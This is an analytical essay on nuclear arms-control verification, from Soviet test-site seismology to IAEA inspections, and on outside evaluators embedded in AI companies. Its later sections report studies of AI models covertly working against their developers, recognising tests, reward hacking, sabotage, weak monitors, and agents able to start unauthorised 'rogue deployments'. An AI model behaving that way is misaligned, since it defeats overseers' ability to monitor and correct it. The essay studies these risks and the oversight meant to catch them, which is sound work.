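On 6 August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, although no treaty required it to stop underground tests. Mikhail Gorbachev, its new leader, said the pause would end that year unless the United States joined, but he kept extending it, and it lasted almost nineteen months. An American environmental group sent seismologists to check that he was keeping his word. This is one of the closest parallels to an AI company that promises to slow down and lets in a private witness.

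### Seismologists at the Soviet test site

President Reagan did not join the pause. His officials suggested that the Soviets had just completed a series of tests and didn't need more for a while, and that they might be cheating with small explosions at their main site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to the American physicist Frank von Hippel that a credible third party be invited to check, and von Hippel went looking for candidates.

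*Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) recounts that two of the three groups he found soon dropped out. An international group of parliamentarians could not monitor the pause unless the US joined it, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986. The Soviets had chosen the NRDC as their witness, but American donors paid for its work, giving about $1 million in three weeks. The NRDC opened its first station on 9 July and had three by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

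The seismologists had already arrived when Gorbachev took the project to the Politburo, where hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor nuclear sites. Gorbachev then suggested dropping the project. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied that the seismologists were already there.

### What the stations could and couldn't record

A seismometer records vibrations in the ground, so monitors have to distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, or detect an explosion that a state has timed to coincide with one. Higher frequencies help, because a distant earthquake produces mostly low ones. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces a Norwegian recording from 1979 in which an earthquake hides a half-kiloton Soviet test at 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, but the test stands out clearly at 3.2 to 5.2 hertz.

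The NRDC planned to put high-frequency instruments in deep boreholes, away from surface noise. It expected them to detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons, thousands of times weaker than the Hiroshima bomb (*Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*, NRDC, 1986). But the teams were still installing them in the spring of 1987, after the pause in testing had ended (Cochran, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, 1987). During the pause, the stations had only surface instruments and covered about seven and a half of the nineteen months. By February 1987, Americans were staffing one station and Soviet scientists the other two (*Soviets to resume N-testing*, The Press, 1987).

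The stations also monitored only one of the two main Soviet test sites. Norwegian instruments were close enough to monitor the other, on Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. On 1 August 1986 the ground shook near that site, where earthquakes are rare. Regional recordings could not establish the cause, but more distant ones later showed that it was an earthquake, as Smith explained in *Geosciences*.

After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 26 February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their equipment around each Soviet test. A military official flew to each station a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and the teams could restart them the day after the test. Getting people back to the stations took longer, so the stations were off about half the time that spring. Cochran, who ran the project for the NRDC, didn't think the shutdowns undermined the project. Its aim was to show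 that outsiders could detect secret tests, and the Americans knew from each shutdown order that a test was coming.

His argument works for a promise not to test at all, since ordering the stations switched off would then be close to admitting a test. It works less well for a limit on the size of tests, because the stations couldn't measure the explosions it applied to. The US and the Soviet Union had agreed on such a limit, 150 kilotons, in 1974.

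### Did the project change anything?

The US had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding that limit, in some cases because of a mistake about geology. The rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from a distance than an American one of equal power. Analysts who corrected too little for this overestimated the Soviet tests. By 1987 more careful work had removed most of the evidence for a violation, and early data from the NRDC stations agreed with that result. In the one-developer model, such work lowers f, the chance of accusing a party that kept its promise.

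The claims about the project's political effects are bigger and harder to check. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to withhold funding for a year from all but the smallest American nuclear tests. The NRDC believed that its project had helped convince key moderates that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Congress dropped the measure before it became law, and didn't force an end to American testing until 1992. Von Hippel and colleagues connect the stations to the 1992 law and to the test-ban treaty of 1996, but they were describing their own project, and the Soviet Union had collapsed by then. The House vote is better evidence because it came so soon after the first station opened, although the Soviet pause in testing had already given Congress a reason to reconsider.

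The pause ended despite the stations. The US went on testing, and after an American test in February 1987 Gorbachev said he was no longer bound. The Reagan administration also obstructed the matching stations in Nevada. It limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of an American measuring technique. The seismologists instead chose the Nevada sites while in California, using slides, maps and rock samples.

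The Reagan administration wanted to keep developing new weapons, so evidence that the Soviets had stopped gave it little reason to stop too. As in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect witness could not have changed that.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because nine of the states whose ratification it requires, including the US, have not ratified it. Its monitoring network is operating anyway, with most of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories running. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans or the air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which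 had a yield of less than a kiloton.

The scientific work began long before governments agreed on a treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how an international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing the methods. The network still has no right to send inspectors to a suspicious site, and will gain it only when the treaty enters into force. In the meantime, its staff have practised. At the first of four exercises in Kazakhstan, in 1999, they set off 100 tons of conventional explosive in a tunnel, and the 2008 exercise involved forty inspectors and forty tons of equipment (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2011).

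Without inspections, disputes about very small explosions are hard to settle. Both Trump administrations accused Russia and China of secret tests. Von Hippel and colleagues say the US has published no evidence against Russia and its seismic evidence against China is ambiguous. In their view, every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with the ban since 1998. That is an impressive record for a treaty with no legal force, but the monitoring network may explain only part of it, because the older nuclear powers had already carried out about two thousand tests between them and had less to gain from another.

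### Counting missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. Inspectors counted missiles and launchers but did not follow the warheads, because the Reagan administration thought verifying their destruction would be too intrusive.

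Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the US accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected without inspectors. Russia denied the accusation. The US left the treaty in 2019 after failing to persuade Russia to give up the missile.

New START, in force from 2011, limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could check how many warheads a particular missile carried, but each bomber counted as one warhead whatever its load. Each side carried out up to 18 inspections a year at declared facilities, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, and the two exchanged large amounts of data.

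The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Russia later set two conditions for returning, neither of which concerned how well the inspections worked. The US had to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

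Russia said it would still respect New START's limits. American officials judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspections would have given them a better basis for judging this. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, but the US did not formally reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*).

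### Nuclear material, and what Iraq left undeclared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from power stations and laboratories to make bombs. Its goals are unusually precise. Inspectors should be able to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

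Nuclear inspectors' deadlines for detecting missing material depend on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect a loss within one month if the material is almost ready to use, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it needs further enrichment. They compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

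In Iraq, inspectors repeatedly found the declared nuclear material where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building equipment to enrich uranium. Some of this work was at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the inspectors visited, but in buildings that Iraq had not declared and they did not enter. Outsiders discovered the extent of the secret work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors' reports were accurate about what they had checked, but falsely reassured anyone who thought the inspections covered the whole country.

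The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. States can choose whether to accept it. An AI evaluator could make a mistake similar to the IAEA's in Iraq by testing every model a company shows her without learning that it has another.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and expanded its secret weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place under a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

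In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. The US suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned far more about the Soviet biological weapons programme when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

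Inspectors might have missed all this. After 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers than any treaty would have given them, yet Iraq still hid most of its biological weapons programme for several years. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the programme's discovery to the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law after a family quarrel. Biological weapons are especially hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Later negotiations to add inspections to the convention failed, and Daley mentions disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

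### What inspectors could not prevent

North Korea's case shows that inspectors can find a breach without being able to stop it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples which showed that North Korea had misreported how much plutonium it had made. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the US, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had no means of keeping North Korea in the treaty, and the governments that could put pressure on it failed to persuade it to stay.

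Governments may also be reluctant to act on what they learn. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government often avoids confronting violators to protect the agreement. The US left the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it, which fits this view, though it spent part of that time trying to get Russia to comply.

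The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar ended better, since the Soviets eventually agreed to remove the radar. In 1987 Velikhov and the NRDC took three members of Congress to see it. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar in a forbidden place, which confirmed the breach, but that it could not direct a battle against incoming missiles, which made the breach less alarming.

Verification can also delay weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, under inspections and sanctions, although it planned to resume them once the sanctions ended. An agreement can be worth having even if a state will eventually leave it, provided it gives others several years to prepare.

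### When inspection reveals too much

In early 1963 the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the US asked for seven. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. The two sides had other differences too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

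Coe and Vaynman think states' fear of revealing military weaknesses to inspectors explains much of why arms control is rare. Arming is expensive, they argue, so rivals have a reason to agree on limits. A state could prove its compliance by opening its bases, so fear of cheating alone can't explain why rivals fail to agree. But inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see where the bases are weak. If the rival would then gain more from attacking or building up its own forces than from keeping the agreement, the first state won't let the inspectors in.

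In their model, one state may arm secretly and its rival monitors it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each round. Success becomes obvious to everyone, and is worth G more to the cheat than being caught and punished. The rival detects a failed attempt with probability τ. An agreement saves the two states a total of S compared with an arms race or war, and the rival can use that saving to reward compliance. With discount factor δ, the state keeps its promise if

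δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.3, k = 0.45, S = 2 and G = 6, the right side is 1.17. The left side reaches that value when τ is 0.5, so the rival must be able to catch half of all failed attempts.

If satellites and spies can do that, the two states don't need inspectors. Suppose that they catch only one attempt in five. Inspectors could catch more, but they would bring back other information. Let everything in dispute be worth 10 over time, of which the rival could expect 6 from a conflict and the inspected state 2, or 8 if it had managed to arm. Let W be what the rival could expect from a conflict after the inspections. Each state must prefer the agreement to walking out, which Coe and Vaynman express as

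1 + 0.9W − 0.45 + 0.9(0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2) ≤ 10.

So W can't be more than 6.7, and the inspectors' discoveries can't be worth more than 0.7 to the rival. Suppose each 10 percentage points of extra detection gives the rival 0.1 at the inspected state's expense. Inspections could then raise detection to 90% before they became too dangerous. The agreement needs only about 58%, which is more than 50% because the leaks also make arming more attractive. But if each 10 points gives the rival 0.3, inspections become too dangerous at about 43%, so no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one state and safe enough for the other.

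The model implies that if inspection gave away nothing useful, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could allow as much inspection as its rival required.

### Battleships, palaces and a missile plant

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with cases from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which were easier to hide among civilians and civilian factories. France wanted inspections, but Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

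In the 1990s, weapons inspectors in Iraq needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the US was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and recordings of Iraqi meetings show officials worrying that further inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but it had none when the US invaded in 2003.

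The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can limit the secrets that inspections reveal. The US first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed much less access. At the one Soviet plant that Americans monitored permanently, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

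These rivalries are important cases because they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Politics may explain many of the same events instead. In *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, Nancy Gallagher (2019) criticizes technical approaches to arms control for neglecting relations between the leading powers. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that the design of inspections can matter only if both sides are willing to make a deal.

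The INF case partly supports these critics. Soviet leaders accepted inspections after deciding that their generals had exaggerated the danger, which was a political judgment as much as a technical one. If the danger of inspection is whatever a government believes it to be, the theory can explain almost any refusal after the fact. Still, Coe and Vaynman show from British cabinet papers and Iraqi recordings that officials raised this fear at the time. In her later *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives politics a larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival's intentions uncertain.

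A trusted third party could avoid this problem by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. But both sides must believe that the third party would report a breach and that neither side could infiltrate it. The UN inspectors in Iraq did not meet the second condition.

Better instruments can also reduce the need for intrusive inspections. American negotiators had said that nobody could distinguish nuclear cruise missiles on ships from conventional ones without such inspections. In 1989 a Soviet helicopter detected a nuclear warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea from 70 metres away, without its crew needing to see inside the weapon.

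### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies to see which ones states had managed to limit. They asked how easily outsiders could distinguish military from civilian uses of each technology, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used it.

| | Specialised | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: agreements with many ways to verify them | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
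| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

AI software seems to belong in the same category as drones and cyber weapons. The same model can write business software or help someone attack a computer network. A company can copy a model far faster than a factory can build a missile, and inspectors would learn little from counting models about how dangerous each one is. Chips and data centres are easier to count, and Daley discusses how governments might monitor them.

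Treaty inspectors also had help from their governments, which used satellites, spies and intercepted messages to tell them where to look and sometimes found what they had missed. An evaluator inside an AI company sees mostly what the company shows her. The nearest substitute for national intelligence is information from employees who come forward.

Secrecy should be easier to manage between companies than between enemy states, because a leak to a rival threatens a company's business rather than a country's security. Evaluators also work for neither rival, and a company can sue an evaluator who leaks its secrets. But a developer's lead may depend on a few ideas that an evaluator could remember and use in her next job. Companies therefore have good reason to restrict what evaluators publish, whereas the NRDC could share its raw recordings of earthquakes in Kazakhstan with anyone because they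 weren't secret.

AI companies could borrow the IAEA's way of setting goals more easily than its methods. A company that promises to pause could specify how large a breach an evaluator must be able to detect, and how soon. The deadline would depend on how quickly the breach could do harm. Monthly visits would be enough for some promises but useless for a promise not to release a dangerous model, because a company could break that promise in an afternoon. The company could also agree to give notice before withdrawing. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, which could not keep the US in the treaty but did give other governments time to respond.

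## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wanted every other frontier developer to do the same, and Altman promised that day that OpenAI would. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR 33 days after the essay, and OpenAI announced its agreements after 65 days, so outsiders can now compare the terms with the promises.

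Until then, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI had supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it had outsiders examine abilities including hacking, deception and working independently on long tasks. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside a company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In Apollo's view, the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and no test of a finished model could have caught it.

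### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic gave the six members company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic also encouraged employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

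Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It argues that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies, and that leaking architectural details would be damaging, while those details usually have little bearing on risk. Staff can share architectural details with explicit approval when they matter to risk. The six evaluators are also kept separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

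Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three levels:

1. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow study and must approve the report before it comes out.
2. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand deletions only in agreed categories, and the evaluator can say publicly whether a deletion was justified.
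3. At the top level, the evaluator has employee-like access and the same publication rights as at the middle level.

So far only METR is at the top level. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing a report, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into a protected category. METR can disclose what access and information it received. Readers may therefore learn that Anthropic deleted something and what METR thinks of the deletion, but not what the deleted text said.

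Anthropic also works with evaluators other than METR. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

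### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and gave each a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives the main terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length.

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors could spot the reasoning behind it.
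- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. The two also have a preliminary agreement for a second test of the monitoring of OpenAI's models.
- Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it wants to know how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success.
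- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Goodfire fits the definition of a verifier least well. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and was turned down. Debugging may make OpenAI's models safer, but a rival can't use it to check whether OpenAI has kept a promise.

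| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 6 | — |
| Duration | "Ongoing" in Amodei's pledge | 4 months | Transluce: 6 weeks |
| Systems open to them | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | METR: samples from one training run. Transluce: internal alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals |
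| Who sets the questions | Broad remit: risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Four specified claims | METR: its own priorities within the agreed run. Transluce: agreed topic. Goodfire: mainly OpenAI's needs |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its August–October assessment | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | — |
| Redaction rights | Anthropic, within agreed categories that it interprets | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — |
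| May say what it could not see or publish | Yes | Yes | — |

(Dashes mark missing information.)

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off during part of a training run, Apollo can search the logs and publish what it finds. If the logs are unclear, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

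The rule keeps gossip out of the reports. But OpenAI also learns from a request for confirmation that an employee talked, and perhaps which one. If that discourages employees from talking, it could lower the probability of detection more than a locked database would.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. It included this in the seven principles for outside assessments that it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible for a flaw that somebody could exploit, but harder to defend for a broken promise, because late reports weaken deterrence between rivals.

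### Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm

Google and Meta have let METR examine their models, but under an earlier and more limited arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. SpaceX's AI arm did not take part.

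None of these three companies appears to have publicly matched Anthropic's arrangement with METR. All three signed the White House accord, which gives them until 31 December to appoint an outside auditor, but they could meet that requirement with an auditor who only reads documents the company supplies. So for now, a developer that wanted to know whether all its American rivals were keeping a promise to slow down could get inside evidence about two companies at most.

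METR works inside both of those companies. This helps in the assurance game, because OpenAI has seen how METR works and can judge how far to trust its reports on Anthropic. But a mistake or a leak at METR would damage both arrangements at once.

### What earlier reviewers found and changed

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. For the pilot review that year, it received an unredacted copy of the report, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and written answers, and it interviewed key employees.

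In March 2026 METR (2026) published its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting arguments were weak. It worried most that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its confidence therefore rested partly on public evidence, which evaluators would not have for an unreleased model.

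Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed both versions. It expected the public report to eventually resemble the revision, but advised people to read its review of the original, which showed what Anthropic had written before the changes. Something similar happened with the February risk report's section on automated research. METR had seen five passages that were not in the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, and in May METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to update the published text. These are the clearest changes from the early reviews. They usefully improved Anthropic's account of its risks, but they don't show that Anthropic trained or released a model differently.

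The next review was harsher. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that on 15 July its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The three METR researchers agreed, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk, which brings the report close to false assurance.

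Some of the private evidence, including examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitors had responded, also led the reviewers to judge two kinds of sabotage more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public report suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items and have people attack its monitoring system from end to end to look for gaps. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions to it, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

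SecureBio had similar access when it reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report. It received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions over two months. It agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very small but not negligible risk of helping someone make known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk of helping with new ones.

All these reviewers agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict, and Anthropic may have been right each time. But until an evaluator publicly contradicts a company that has given it access, outsiders can't tell whether the arrangement would survive a serious disagreement.

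METR's exercise with four companies went further than a review of documents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that AI agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without the company's permission. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found several in its controls, but he also found that the models were too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage yet. The companies made few redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions, and METR identified those in its report.

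METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI was using up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system. METR has not verified this, but it has a preliminary agreement for another assessment, in which it could test the fixes. If they work, they are better evidence that an outsider had an effect than a revised report is, because OpenAI changed a safeguard.

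### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The work began before Amodei's pledge, and its terms gave Anthropic more control than the October arrangement did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered.

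The study found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that no tracker could have seen. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true value could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

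Anthropic's public statement was compatible with its own best estimate, so it was not a lie, but the rounding favoured the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An insider and an outsider read much the same evidence differently, which matters because a promise that depends on a threshold is only as reliable as the judgment about when the company has reached it.

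METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate from a composite of many benchmarks was 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

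A range that wide makes a promise about pace hard to verify. If Anthropic were moving at twice its old speed and slowed down by a quarter as promised, its new speed would be 1.5 times the old one, well inside the range METR considered plausible before the slowdown. An evaluator this uncertain could miss a broken promise or wrongly accuse a company of breaking one.

### When the evidence stays inside

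Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for this assessment. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing evidence that helped rivals speed up would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But the same argument would apply to almost any measurement of a company's research speed, so a promise about pace may be the hardest kind to verify in public.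 The four-company exercise on misaligned agents had far fewer important redactions, probably because its findings were less useful to competitors.

METR's right to disclose redactions limits the harm they do, because a company that removed evidence merely to avoid embarrassment would risk having the evaluator say so. In this case METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Readers who trust METR can update on its conclusion, but others learn little except that Anthropic gave an evaluator access.

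Anthropic also narrowed the study while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached any conclusion. The public knows about the change because METR disclosed it. Brinsa also reports that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself.

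The October terms would make similar redactions harder, since Anthropic now has to fit each one into an agreed category. But Anthropic decides what fits, so the first reports under those terms will be better evidence than the announcement of how much the terms limit redactions.

### Did OpenAI do what Altman promised?

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but according to OpenAI's announcement, assessors receive access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and says people should be glad OpenAI did this when nobody forced it to. He also cites former OpenAI safety researchers who consider the conditions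 unacceptable.

OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase in meeting its commitments under the White House accord. It may well comply, because the accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's September pledge and suspects that the company is retreating from it. On the day of the announcement, Altman said that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable". That leaves open whether employee-level access is still coming.

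Apollo's position is more awkward than OpenAI's. In September it argued that meaningful outside testing required employee-level access, but in November it accepted what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Apollo seems to acknowledge the gap by using the word "towards" in the title. It considers its right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the deal. That right helps only if Apollo uses it, and its two planned reports are supposed to include the questions it couldn't assess.

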